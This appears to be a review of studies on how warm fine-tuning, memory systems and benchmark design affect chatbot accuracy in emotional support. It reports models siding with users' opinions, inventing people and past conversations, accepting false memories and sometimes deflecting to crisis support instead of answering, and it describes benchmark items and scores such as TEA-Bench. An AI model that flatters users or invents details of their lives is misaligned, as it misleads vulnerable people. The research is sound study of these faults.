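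Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that matched the skills being tested. Even uniformly warm training on this set left Llama's scores on trivia, misconceptions and medical exams unchanged. Some examples came from the training portions of some of the same tests, including the medical exam, so the model had already been trained on similar questions. But none came from the trivia or misconception sets, where scores were also unchanged.

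In this experiment, Llama's honesty under pressure fell from 50% to 27% with warm training, but only to 42% with the adaptive tone. The adaptive versions of the other two models also scored higher than the warm versions. Adaptive training reduced how often Llama sided with the user's stated opinion, but only from 96.3% to 90.4% of questions.

An adaptive tone also made emotional support less empathetic in the larger experiment, where a language model rated Llama's replies to mental-health questions for empathy from 1 to 5. Warm training raised the score from 3.47 to 4.28, while the adaptive version, which was supposed to be warm with these users, scored 3.36. With the smaller, matched set, the two versions scored nearly the same, at 3.61 and 3.57.

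Shi and colleagues wrote EMOFACT to test how emotion affects accuracy. It places a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after 1,664 ordinary questions. They ran it on the original Llama and DeepSeek models and on the warm and adaptive versions trained with matched data. Trivia scores never improved and fell by up to 5 points. Honesty under pressure rose in all six models. Accuracy on a test of medical reasoning fell in five of the six. It fell most in the original Llama, from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes pointed the user to crisis support instead of answering. Emotion did not consistently lower the warm versions' scores more than the originals', which conflicts with the Oxford result on sadness. However, the two studies used different emotional sentences, training data and question formats, so this finding doesn't refute the Oxford result.

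### Which control answers which objection

A little algebra helps here. Let F be the effect of fine-tuning on these conversations at all, W the effect of making them warm and C the effect of making them cold. If the effects simply add up, then

change in the warm model = F + W

change in the cold model = F + C

When questions included a sad remark, the warm version of Qwen-32B lost 20.8 points of accuracy and the cold version lost 0.6. This gap of about 20 points is the difference between the effects of warm and cold training. Distribution shift cannot explain it, because both versions learned from the same conversations.

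The subtraction alone doesn't isolate W, the effect of warmth, but for the larger models the cold control answers most of the objection that fine-tuning itself lowered accuracy. The warm Qwen-32B lost between 5 and 27.5 points depending on the situation, while the cold version's change stayed near zero in every one. Warmth could still be harmless if fine-tuning lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 20 points and cold wording raised it by nearly as much. Cold wording may well help, since short, direct answers resemble those that score well on the tests, and the cold Llama-70B did improve. But its benefit would have to match the harm from fine-tuning in every situation, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

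The cold versions provide much less evidence about small models, because Ibrahim and colleagues trained no cold version of Llama-8B or Mistral-Small. Llama-8B was also the only model that lost general knowledge, as one would expect if fine-tuning had damaged it. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only models of this size on these conversations, and their neutral version measures F directly. The two groups therefore never ran the same comparison on the same model.

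Several other differences make the neutral result weaker evidence against the Oxford finding than it first appears:

- Shi and colleagues tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions. Ibrahim and colleagues found their losses in free-text answers and saw almost none on a multiple-choice test, so on that format the two studies largely agree.
- Their training was heavier, with nearly five times as many passes through a conversation and twice the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) used for the Oxford group's open models. That should make F larger.
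- The neutral version used raw replies from the collection, while the warm version used replies that a model had rewritten. If rewriting also tidied them up, the improvement could hide some of the cost of warmth.
- No neutral version faced sad users, and that is where the Oxford group found its largest average gap for any single remark.

Shi and colleagues themselves provide some of the best evidence that warmth matters. They used the Oxford group's instruction to tell Llama-3.1-8B, without fine-tuning it, to behave like the user's closest friend. Compared with a plain instruction, this lowered the model's score from 74% to 58% on misconceptions and from 55% to 43% on the medical exam. Distribution shift from training cannot explain these drops, because the model was not fine-tuned. The instruction's length does not obviously explain them either, because another detailed instruction, to be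 warm only with emotional messages, raised both scores. However, the friend instruction also raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a more detailed prompt helped a weak model organise its reasoning.

The abstract's claim that "warmth is not the root cause" is too strong. The paper's results do show that a before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of warmth, especially in small models, and that warmth applied to every kind of question does more harm than warmth kept for emotional ones.

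An experiment could settle most of this disagreement by fine-tuning small and large models on warm, cold and neutral versions of the same conversations, with a single model doing all three rewrites and each training run repeated several times. The fine-tuned models would then answer free-text questions with and without expressions of sadness and false beliefs. Shi and colleagues would be right about the cause if the neutral models did as badly as the warm ones, and Ibrahim and colleagues would be right if the neutral models did as well as the cold ones. I expect small neutral models to fall in between.

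### From wrong answers to invented husbands

All of these results concern questions with known correct answers. An invented husband is a different kind of error because nobody asked about him. The grading in the Oxford experiment would usually have missed him, since it accepted a reply if any part of it contained the right answer. For example, the warm Qwen-32B correctly named Algeria as the birthplace of Yves Saint Laurent, but added that his family moved to France when he was six months old. He actually grew up in Algeria, but the reply still counts as correct under that rule.

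There are reasons to expect warm training to produce more invented details. The instructions for the warm rewrites asked for the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", for empathy specific to the user's situation and for a tone "suggesting ongoing rapport". A model can't easily do all that for a stranger without assuming things. One of the sample replies from Ibrahim and colleagues shows the problem. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologised for "the mix-up earlier" and thanked the user for pointing it out. The test consisted of single messages, so there had been no earlier mix-up. (The name it gave was also wrong.)

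This is one reply, and the original model might have produced something similar. Warm replies were also shorter on average, which leaves less room for invented details. The experiments suggest that warmth can make a model less accurate when it answers freely. This makes it plausible that warm models invent more details, but the experiments don't estimate how many.

A study of simulated victims offers weak evidence that emotion and invented details occur together. In *VicSim*, Li, Liu and Huang (2025) trained a small Llama model to play people who text a campus safety service about incidents such as noise or theft. The model was given a short summary of each case and sometimes added details that the summary left out. In one conversation, it added that a disturbance had lasted about an hour and that the victim was worried about things getting worse. Negative emotion appeared in 68.23% of the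 model's sentences whose details mostly didn't match the summary, compared with 21.70% of such sentences by real people.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Li and colleagues don't report how emotional the model's accurate sentences were, and the model was more emotional than people in general, so its inaccurate sentences may have been no more emotional than its accurate ones. The real people were also describing events they had witnessed, so a detail missing from the summary could still be true. Finally, the model was playing a person in distress, not comforting one as a support chatbot has to.

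A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could send the same messages from distressed users to the warm, neutral and cold models, then count the relatives, events and earlier conversations that appear in the replies but not in the messages.

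## Why do chatbots misremember what users told them earlier?

A language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. It seems to remember earlier messages because other software gives it those messages again, or notes about them. The software that stores and retrieves these notes is called a memory system. This system can introduce errors when it writes, retrieves or fails to update a note, and the model can add more when it writes the reply.

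Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister thinks she should leave her boyfriend, then mentions her sister again a month later. A chatbot that has forgotten the remark might ask what her sister thinks of him, while one that invents details might say her sister has always liked him. Many tests count both responses as failures, but only the second gives the user a false account of her own life. Forgetting can also lead to inventing, since a model that no longer has the sister's opinion available may make one up.

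### How much a model can read at once

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can read when writing a reply, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Synthius-Mem* (Gadzhiev and Kislov, 2026) puts the windows of leading models at 200,000 to a million tokens. That is enough for most conversations, but the model has to reread the whole history for every reply. In the paper's example of 500 messages averaging 50 tokens, the history reaches 25,000 tokens. If half of those messages are replies, the model will have read about 3.1 million tokens by the end (50 × 250²), and a conversation twice as long would take four times as many.

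To avoid this cost, some chatbots send the model only the most recent messages. A chatbot that sends the last 20 messages of a 500-message conversation leaves out 96% of it. Models can also miss details when they receive the whole conversation, because they tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. When Gadzhiev and Kislov gave a model entire simulated conversations, it answered 85% of the questions about them correctly.

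Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCompanion*, measured how far back a chatbot needs to look. They released ten real relationships between people and a companion chatbot, with 27,218 messages over up to 120 days. In a random sample, only 3.4% of the users' messages depended on anything outside the current exchange. For those that did, the furthest message needed was a median of 2,157 messages back. The latest 8,000 tokens contained the needed message 11% of the time, and the latest 128,000 tokens 45% of the time. A chatbot with a short window will therefore seem fine in nearly every exchange but fail on the few that depend on a remark from last month. Two of the ten people account for 73% of the messages, and language models did most of the labeling, so the exact figures may not carry over to other users.

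### From a remark to a note

Memory systems use a language model to turn conversations into short notes, a step called extraction, so that the chatbot doesn't have to reread everything. These notes can contain mistakes. For example, when the correct note is "The user's sister thinks the user should leave her boyfriend," the model might instead write "The user is thinking of leaving her husband," which attributes the sister's opinion to the user and changes the boyfriend to a husband.

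ChatGPT's notes about real users contain guesses too. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 notes about users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had donated their chat histories. ChatGPT had written 96% of them without a detectable request from the user. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each note with what the user had written, and it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, the user had asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. The 4% is probably too high, because some notes drew on uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

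The paper's abstract describes 84% of the notes as directly grounded. That figure comes from counting how many of a note's words appear somewhere in the user's history, which can't detect when a note loses track of who said something. Every word of "should leave him" appears in the original remark, so the words match even if the note attributes the thought to the wrong person.

A chatbot's notes about a user can also come from its own words. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) built long conversations between a chatbot and 20 simulated users. The chatbot sometimes mentioned false memories that the user didn't confirm. Five memory systems stored between 19% and 55% of these claims as facts about the user. In one example, the chatbot recalled the support of two friends, Linda and Mark. The user's reply named Linda and Joseph, but the system stored Mark.

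Saved notes can make an invented detail permanent. If the chatbot once wrote "your husband" and the user didn't correct it, the system may store a note that she is married. Later replies that mention a husband will then look grounded, because the model did get that detail from its notes.

### Opinions that turn into facts

Condensing a conversation also tends to remove signs of doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave memory systems casual remarks about a fictional employee in five wordings, such as a user's mention that Alice had been promoted to administrator. Two products that condense conversations into facts, mem0 and LangMem, turned all five into flat statements, while a system that stored messages word for word kept the original phrasing. mem0 did the same to at least four of the five wordings with each of the four language models Kwon tried in it. Another product, Zep,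 didn't turn "probably" into a fact, but it dropped the source of a claim in all 12 cases.

Kwon then had five models use such notes to decide whether Alice should get access to a computer system. When the note falsely stated, without qualification, that she was an administrator, all five wrongly approved 81% of requests. Adding "a user states" to the note lowered the figure for only one model. Adding "probably" lowered it to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model. The models' decisions depended on how certain the note sounded and mostly not on where the claim came from.

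The important word in the sister's remark is therefore "thinks". A model that receives that word will probably treat leaving as one person's view. If the note instead says "The user should leave her boyfriend," the model may treat the matter as settled and ask how her packing is going. This is an extrapolation from experiments on office decisions with made-up facts.

Chatbots can also store a remark without recording when it was true. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied 7,051 notes from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They describe passing symptoms that ChatGPT stored as ongoing conditions, such as a "persistent dry cough". In the same way, ChatGPT could record one bad week with a partner as an unhappy relationship. They give examples but no count, so it is not known how common such notes are.

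### When the situation changes

If the couple make up but the old note stays in place, the chatbot will go on treating them as close to separation. OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming*, its June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, that the older saved notes tended to become outdated and incorrect. The new system revises notes in the background, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore into a past one. But a quarrel, unlike a trip, has no end date, so the system can detect a reconciliation only if the user mentions it, and it must then connect the news with the right note.

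When Kwon included the news that Alice was no longer an administrator in a conversation, mem0 and LangMem updated their notes, and the model wrongly approved none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, the old note remained, and the model wrongly approved 11 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem.

Memory systems often miss changes even when users report them. The table gives percentages from Chen and colleagues' simulated conversations. "Unconfirmed claims" are false memories that the chatbot mentioned and the user didn't confirm.

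| System | Expected notes stored | Unconfirmed claims stored | Updates missed | Questions answered wrongly | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mem0 | 43 | 43 | 74 | 19 | 28 |
| Memobase | 15 | 19 | 94 | 30 | 35 |
| MemOS | 74 | 55 | 37 | 15 | 18 |
| Supermemory | 42 | 48 | 82 | 22 | 24 |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 52 | 22 | 23 |

The systems made few wrong updates, at most about 1%, but missed between 37% and 94% of the changes. So when a chatbot states something outdated as fact, its memory system has usually failed to record the change. MemOS did best on every measure except unconfirmed claims, of which it stored the most. Several of the paper's authors work for MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS.

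Memobase stored the fewest notes and led to the most wrong answers, as one would expect if missing notes caused guessing. But in a harder version of the test, the researchers padded the conversations with irrelevant text, and mem0 stored only 3% of the expected notes. Wrong answers fell slightly, to 17%, while unanswered questions rose to 55%. A model with almost no notes can apparently leave a question unanswered instead of guessing, so a few half-relevant notes may be more likely to cause wrong answers than no notes at all.

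Updating a memory also depends on telling people apart. If the user has a sister and also a friend who has just left her husband, the system might merge the two women and record that the sister is getting divorced. Five of the six systems in Chen and colleagues' test were less accurate at storing relationships than personal facts. For example, mem0's accuracy was 28% for relationships and 34% for personal facts. This is a concern for emotional support, where so much of the distress involves other people.

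### Why a search always finds something

A memory system with many notes has to choose which ones to give the model. Most systems convert each note, and the user's new message, into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A common measure of the match between a message q and a note n is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity(q, n) = (q · n) / (|q| |n|)

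The system then returns the k notes with the highest scores. Chen and colleagues set k to 20 for each question. Unless the developer also sets a minimum score, the search returns k notes even if they are all poor matches.

Suppose the user asks what she said about her brother's opinion of her boyfriend, though she has never mentioned it. The note about her sister will probably come first, since it also gives a relative's opinion of him. The model receives that note as if it were relevant and may reply that her brother thinks she should leave.

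A minimum similarity score would let the search return nothing, but it would filter out only the notes that are clearly irrelevant. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) found that memory systems returned many notes even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. Most of those notes had low scores, so a minimum would remove them. But for questions that only seemed to be about the user, the notes from one system, MemU, had an average similarity of around 80%. A note can score high because it shares the question's subject, even if it doesn't contain the answer.

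Searches also miss notes that do exist. Behnam and colleagues report that when a real user's message depended on something said much earlier, a keyword search put a needed message among its top five results only 25% of the time.

### Questions with no answer

LoCoMo, a widely used test of chatbot memory, includes questions like the one about the brother. Its ten conversations are synthetic. Of its 1,986 questions, 446 are unanswerable or misleading by design, according to *MemMark* (2026).

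Many evaluations leave these questions out. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) uses only the other 1,540, citing earlier practice. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) excludes them because most of the methods it compares don't support them. A model gains nothing on the remaining questions by admitting that it doesn't know, which creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in general benchmarks. A high score therefore doesn't show what a memory system does when asked about something the user never mentioned.

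Including unanswerable questions in a memory test helps only if they are scored sensibly. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) gives a point if the answer contains the words "no information available", so "You haven't told me what he thinks" would score zero. A system that gave the stock phrase every time would get all 446 unanswerable questions right without remembering anything, so the score means little without the results on answerable questions. Gadzhiev and Kislov report that their own company's product scored 99.55% on the unanswerable questions and 94.37% overall, on a version of the test with 1,813 questions. If these results hold up outside the company, a system can avoid inventing details without losing much recall, at least in simulated conversations.

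### Old details in new replies

An accurate note can still spoil a reply if the model uses it in the wrong place, such as by mentioning a user's sister in response to a request for a pasta recipe. Hu and colleagues call this over-personalisation and test for three forms of it: irrelevant personal references, repetition of the same details, and sycophancy. They built 1,700 questions from LoCoMo's simulated conversations and tested six models with and without memory systems. Adding memory lowered the scores by 26% to 61%.

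Part of that drop is automatic, because a model without notes can't bring up the user's life unprompted and so scores nearly 100% on irrelevance. *Recalling Too Well* makes a fairer comparison for sycophancy by giving models either a memory system or the plain chat history. On scientific questions, models showed two to four times as much sycophancy with the memory systems as with the plain history.

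The part of *OP-Bench* most relevant to invented details uses questions about things the user never said. A score of 100 means the model always rejects the false memory, and 0 means it always accepts it. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without notes and between 22 and 27 with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen models scored 26 to 37 without notes, and lower with them. If a user asks whether the chatbot remembers her sister apologising, which she never mentioned, a low-scoring model will often say it does.

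Models also readily bring up the past in real conversations. Behnam and colleagues tested them on messages that could be answered without earlier context, such as the opening of a new session. The models never referred to the past when they had no earlier messages to read, but did so in 60.8% of replies when given ten earlier messages, whether or not those were relevant. When the researchers labeled the same messages "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns from this chat", references to the past rose by 10 to 14 percentage points. These references weren't necessarily false, but they suggest that models tend to use a memory simply because it is available.

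The same study also had three AI systems, including one running Claude Opus 5.5, read each person's full history and write a description of that person. They recovered 86% to 89% of the entries in the reference description. But even with every message available, they added about 70 to 80 entries that weren't in the reference for every 100 they recovered. Some of these may be fair readings that the reference left out, since a language model drafted it before people reviewed it.

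### What is known about commercial chatbots

ChatGPT is the only one of the three best-known services whose stored notes have been compared with what users wrote. Both studies used data from before the June 2026 change to its memory, so their figures may not describe the current version. Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figure for factual recall, which is 82.8%, up from 41.5% in 2024. As OpenAI describes the test, a reply passes if it correctly uses what the user said earlier, so the 17% that fail could reflect forgotten facts or invented ones.

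ChatGPT users can read a summary of what the system remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* cautions that the summary may omit details and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. A user who sees a false memory in a reply may therefore not be able to find its source.

Nobody seems to have published a rate of memory errors for Character.AI or Replika. Character.AI lets users write down key facts for a character to remember, but the company doesn't guarantee perfect recall, Wang (2025) reports in *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature*. Research on Replika has relied on interviews and surveys, and Behnam and colleagues point out that these record what people say about their conversations afterwards. A user may well notice when a companion gets a detail about her sister wrong, but an interview can't establish whether the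 system lost the detail, stored it badly or never received it.

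## How often do models invent details of a user's situation?

*TEA-Bench* measures how often models invent details of a user's situation more directly than any other published test. Nine language models were tested without access to outside tools. Depending on the model, between 11% and 71% of the replies that stated facts included an ungrounded one. Sui and colleagues released the test in January 2026 and published it at a computational linguistics conference that July. The test's users are also language models, and the details it counts are mostly about time and place.

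### A hidden time and place

Sui and colleagues took 81 scenarios from ExTES, an earlier collection of emotional support conversations written by language models. They kept only situations described in more than 30 words, then had a language model choose a plausible time, city and type of place for each one. In the example they gave the model, a person who has just been laid off is in a New York cafe at 2:30 on a January afternoon. A map service supplied the name and coordinates of a real place. The researchers threw out scenarios in which the time or place didn't fit the story.

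The model being tested gets none of this information. In half of the experiment it could look up the time and place with tools such as a clock and a map. The figures here come from the other half, in which it had no tools and could learn these facts only from the user. (Tools lowered the hallucination rate of all nine models.)

Another language model plays the user. It is given the situation, the time, the place and one of two temperaments. Action-oriented users feel better when they do something and respond well to concrete suggestions, while emotion-oriented users want to feel understood before they accept advice. The published scores are consistent with one conversation per scenario with each type of user, or 162 conversations for each model.

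The simulated user's first message must be hesitant and leave out key details, such as "I had a terrible day at work and I can't face going home." The user may then disagree, change the subject or end the conversation, which lasts at most 15 turns. Whenever an automatic detector finds an ungrounded fact in a reply, the user's next message expresses doubt about it.

### What the detector counts

The detector is a language model with a long set of instructions. After each reply, it reads the whole conversation but checks only that reply. It finds content that depends on concrete facts, such as a named place, an event, the time or the weather, and splits it into the smallest separate claims. It then looks for each claim in the user's earlier messages and any tool results. Reasonable extensions of facts found there are acceptable, so a reply may call a park quiet if the user or a tool result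 mentioned the park. If any claim is unsupported, the whole reply counts as hallucinated.

The table applies these rules to some possible replies to the message about the terrible day, assuming no tools.

| Reply | States facts? | Ungrounded? |
|---|---|---|
| "That sounds exhausting. I'm glad you told me." | No | No |
| "Writing in a journal might help." | No | No |
| "Before you go home, could you tell a friend what happened at work?" | Yes | No |
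| "Riverside Park is nearly empty at this hour." | Yes | Yes |
| "Put on *Kind of Blue* and close your eyes." | Yes | Yes |

The last reply recommends a real album, which may be good advice, but it fails because the user never mentioned the album and no tool returned it. Content without a source counts as hallucinated even if it is true. This rule covers general knowledge as well as details of the user's life, so a model without tools would fail for correctly naming a national crisis line.

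The detector may be too lenient with invented people. "Walking in to your husband must feel like a second shift" introduces a husband, but the detector may ignore it because the sentence expresses sympathy and the instructions exclude pure emotional support. The instructions also give places, events, times, weather and named things as examples of facts, but not relatives. The published rates therefore probably miss some of the inventions that would matter most to a user.

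### From ten replies to three numbers

For each conversation, let T be the number of replies, F the number that state facts and H the number that contain an ungrounded fact. Sui and colleagues calculate:

factual share = F / T

hallucination share = H / T

hallucination rate = H / F

Suppose a conversation has ten replies. Eight of them state facts, and two of those eight contain something ungrounded. The factual share is 8/10 = 0.8, the hallucination share is 2/10 = 0.2, and the hallucination rate is 2/8 = 0.25.

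All three numbers are counted per reply, so a reply with five ungrounded facts counts the same as a reply with one. Longer replies are therefore likely to score worse, because they usually contain more facts. If each fact has a 10% chance of being ungrounded, independently of the others, the chance that a reply contains at least one ungrounded fact is 10% for a reply with one fact and 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, for a reply with five. *TEA-Bench* instructed models to keep each message under 30 words. A chatbot that writes several paragraphs at a time could do much worse on the same measure, even if each of its facts were just as likely to be grounded.

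Sui and colleagues calculate a model's overall result by averaging each number over its conversations, so a short conversation counts as much as a long one. The average rate leaves out conversations in which no reply stated a fact. As a result, dividing the published hallucination share by the published factual share doesn't give exactly the published rate. Suppose the model has the conversation above and a second one with ten replies, two of which state facts, both grounded. The second conversation has a factual share of 0.2, a hallucination share of 0 and a rate of 0. Over the two conversations, the average factual share is 0.5 and the average hallucination share is 0.1. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.2, but the average rate is 0.125.

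The real results have the same kind of gap. For Qwen3-8B, the hallucination share divided by the factual share is about 17%, while the published rate is 11%. Dividing gives the higher figure for all nine models, which suggests that the conversations with the most factual replies also had the largest proportion of ungrounded ones. The higher figure is probably the better measure of what proportion of a model's factual replies were ungrounded.

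### Results for nine models

These are the percentages without tools, from the lowest hallucination rate to the highest.

| Model | Factual share | Hallucination share | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.28 | 8.78 | 11.41 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 62.21 | 11.35 | 14.51 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.81 | 15.68 | 21.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.38 | 21.60 | 24.95 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.23 | 37.58 | 50.60 |
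| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64.44 | 41.85 | 62.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.71 | 54.59 | 64.92 |
| Qwen-Plus | 75.98 | 57.26 | 68.81 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79.48 | 61.05 | 71.21 |

In a conversation with ten replies, Qwen3-235B would on average include an ungrounded fact in about six of them, and Qwen3-8B in about one.

A model can be specific without inventing much. GPT-4o-mini stated facts more often than any other model, but about 61% of all its replies contained only grounded facts, compared with 18% for Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o-mini had no tools, so its grounded facts must have come from the user.

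Every model stated facts less often to emotion-oriented users, who mainly want to be heard, than to action-oriented users. Five models also had a lower hallucination rate with emotion-oriented users, but the other four had a higher one. Qwen3-14B's rate was 14% with the first group and 30% with the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash put an ungrounded fact into 58% of all its replies to emotion-oriented users, compared with 52% of its replies to action-oriented users.

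### Why the larger Qwen models did worse

The number in each Qwen3 model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Among the five models, the hallucination rate rises with every increase in size, from 11% to 71%. This is surprising because larger models usually do better on tests.

Larger models state facts more often, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Qwen3-8B stated facts in 52% of its replies and Qwen3-235B in 79%. If Qwen3-235B's facts had been ungrounded in the same proportion as Qwen3-8B's, about 13% of its replies would have contained an ungrounded fact. The actual figure was 61%, so most of the increase comes from the larger model's facts more often having no source.

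The models also differ in more than size. The two largest are separate "Instruct" releases, so their training differed from that of the other three. Qwen3-Next-80B also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one word, which makes it the smallest of the five by that measure, yet it has the second-highest rate. The 8B, 14B and 32B models make a fairer comparison, and their rates still rise with size, from 11% to 22% to 51%, but these are only three models from one company.

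The instructions given to the models may explain the invented details better than model size does. They tell the model to look things up without being asked, such as nearby parks for a stressed user, and to work the results into a casual message without mentioning the lookup. Sui and colleagues describe this as the prompt for all their experiments. If that includes the half without tools, those models were told to find a park but had no way to search for one. A model that follows instructions closely might then name a park anyway, while a weaker one might miss the instruction and offer sympathy. In that case, larger models would invent more details because they follow instructions more closely.

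This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to check by rerunning the test without the lines about lookups. If it is right, the published rates overstate how often the same models would invent a place in an ordinary chat, where nobody has told them to find one.

The strict rule about sources could add to the effect, because a larger model can name more real songs, books and organisations, and each one it names without a source counts against it. Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's replies stated no facts, which keeps its score low but also means that many of its users received comfort and general suggestions with nothing specific to their situation.

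### Checking the detector against people

To find out whether the detector was reliable, Sui and colleagues picked 150 replies at random and had people judge them using the same written definitions. Their accuracy figures correspond to these counts:

| | Person found an ungrounded fact | Person found none |
|---|---|---|
| Detector found an ungrounded fact | 51 | 6 |
| Detector found none | 16 | 77 |

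People agreed with 51 of the detector's 57 flags, a precision of 89%. The detector caught 51 of the 67 replies that people flagged, a recall of 76%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.70. People flagged 45% of the replies and the detector flagged 38%, so the published hallucination shares are probably somewhat low on average.

For the models with the lowest rates, false alarms matter more than misses. The detector flagged 6 of the 83 replies that people considered clean, or about 7%. A model that never invented anything would therefore still have a hallucination share of about 7%, and Qwen3-8B's was only 8.78%. The usual correction for such errors is:

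true share = (measured share − 0.072) / (0.761 − 0.072)

Correcting for the detector's mistakes gives about 2% for Qwen3-8B and 78% for Qwen3-235B, which widens the gap between the two models. These figures are rough, because the false-alarm rate was estimated from six replies and is unlikely to be the same for every model. With emotion-oriented users, for instance, the detector flagged only 5.85% of Qwen3-8B's replies, which is below the estimated false-alarm rate.

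The check has other limits. Three annotators judged 50 replies each, with no overlap, so the check can't show how often people agree with one another. The detector and the annotators agreed less (kappa 0.62) on whether a reply stated any facts at all, and the hallucination rate also depends on that judgment. The annotators used the detector's own definitions, so the check can confirm only that the detector applies them roughly as a person would, not that they are the right definitions for invented details.

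### Simulated users and chosen scenarios

Several features of the test probably raise the rates. Every scenario has a time and place that the model doesn't know, the first message deliberately withholds details, and the instructions encourage local suggestions. A real person who opens with three paragraphs about a divorce gives the model far more information. Other features lower the rates. The replies are short, and the detector doesn't check for invented relatives or motives. These effects can't be reliably combined, so the results can't serve as an upper or lower limit for ordinary use.

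The simulated user's doubts also affect the count, but it is hard to predict whether they raise or lower it. Some models may become more careful after the user questions their mention of a park that doesn't exist. A real user who hadn't noticed the mistake would say nothing, and the model might go on to invent more details, such as the park's opening hours.

Simulated users can also turn an invention into a grounded fact. Suppose a reply suggests calling "your sister" and the simulated user answers that she would only worry. Even if the scenario contains no sister, the user has now mentioned one, so later replies that refer to her count as grounded. The detector in *TEA-Bench* examines only the chatbot's side of the conversation. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) includes a check on the simulated user's side.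 A language model compares each statement by a simulated smoker with the smoker's written profile and lists any facts that aren't in it.

Simulated people can also behave in ways that real ones wouldn't. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a simulated user in crisis kept messaging ChatGPT-5 to say that they were calling a helpline, then riding in an ambulance, then at the hospital. The chatbot replied encouragingly each time. That simulator was not calibrated against real conversations. *TEA-Bench* did compare its automatic scores for support quality with human ratings, but the raters were reading simulated conversations.

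### Newer models and neighbouring tests

All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and the ones from OpenAI and Google were small, inexpensive versions even then. No *TEA-Bench* results for newer models seem to have been published. The pattern among the Qwen models is a reason not to assume that more capable models invent less, but it is weak evidence that they invent more, because it has so many possible explanations.

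Other tests of emotional support include newer models but mostly measure things other than invented details. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) ran 28 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, through 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated people in Chinese and English. Language models scored the replies on ten abilities and checked them for 18 kinds of fault. Some of these faults overlap with invented details, such as diagnosing a user who didn't ask, passing judgment on someone the user is in conflict with, or promising too much, but none records whether a reply contained a fact that the user never supplied.

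The closest that Liu and colleagues come to measuring invented details is a note that a good reply in a crisis never invents a hotline number, which is one small part of a broad score for boundaries and safety. Their scale for emotional validation gives 5 or 6 out of 10 to a reply that "voices what the user left unsaid". A counsellor's good guess would earn that score, but so might a confident remark about an invented husband, unless the judge checked whether the transcript mentions one.

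*Being Kind Isn't Always Being Safe* uses 500 mental-health prompts to test for "affective hallucination". The term refers to replies so emotionally immersive that they create a false sense of someone being there, not to invented facts in general. The test scores replies for emotional entanglement, the illusion of presence and the encouragement of dependence. A reply such as "I'm sitting right beside you" would score badly, and it is also an invented detail about the chatbot. The three criteria would not cover a made-up clinic on Harbour Street.

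## How often do chatbots get mental-health facts wrong, and what is known about real use?

In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) sent 2,075 constructed messages to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They found errors in 6.5% of the replies, counting made-up clinics as well as wrong statements about illness and treatment. They also found that 13.2% of the replies left out clinical or safety information that the message called for. No comparable figure seems to exist for real conversations, where most of the evidence comes from app reviews and from screenshots that users chose to post.

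### Medication questions and crisis messages

GPT-4o wrote each message in the first person, combining one of ten topics and a situation with up to three facts about the user (such as age group or employment) and up to two emotional tones (such as hopeless or confused). About 29% of the situations came from natural sources such as the peer-support forums on Reddit and HealingWell, and the researchers wrote the rest. Experts screened the messages for plausibility. Three people labeled every reply, and a senior team settled their disagreements.

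| Topic | Messages | Hallucinations (%) | Omissions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 174 | 10.9 | 13.2 |
| Finding professional care | 155 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Anxiety | 300 | 8.3 | 14.0 |
| Depression | 348 | 7.5 | 18.7 |
| Relationships | 179 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Treatment approaches | 272 | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 4.3 | 36.2 |
| Other conditions alongside | 189 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Identity and self-perception | 184 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
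| Administrative and legal | 98 | 0.0 | 6.1 |

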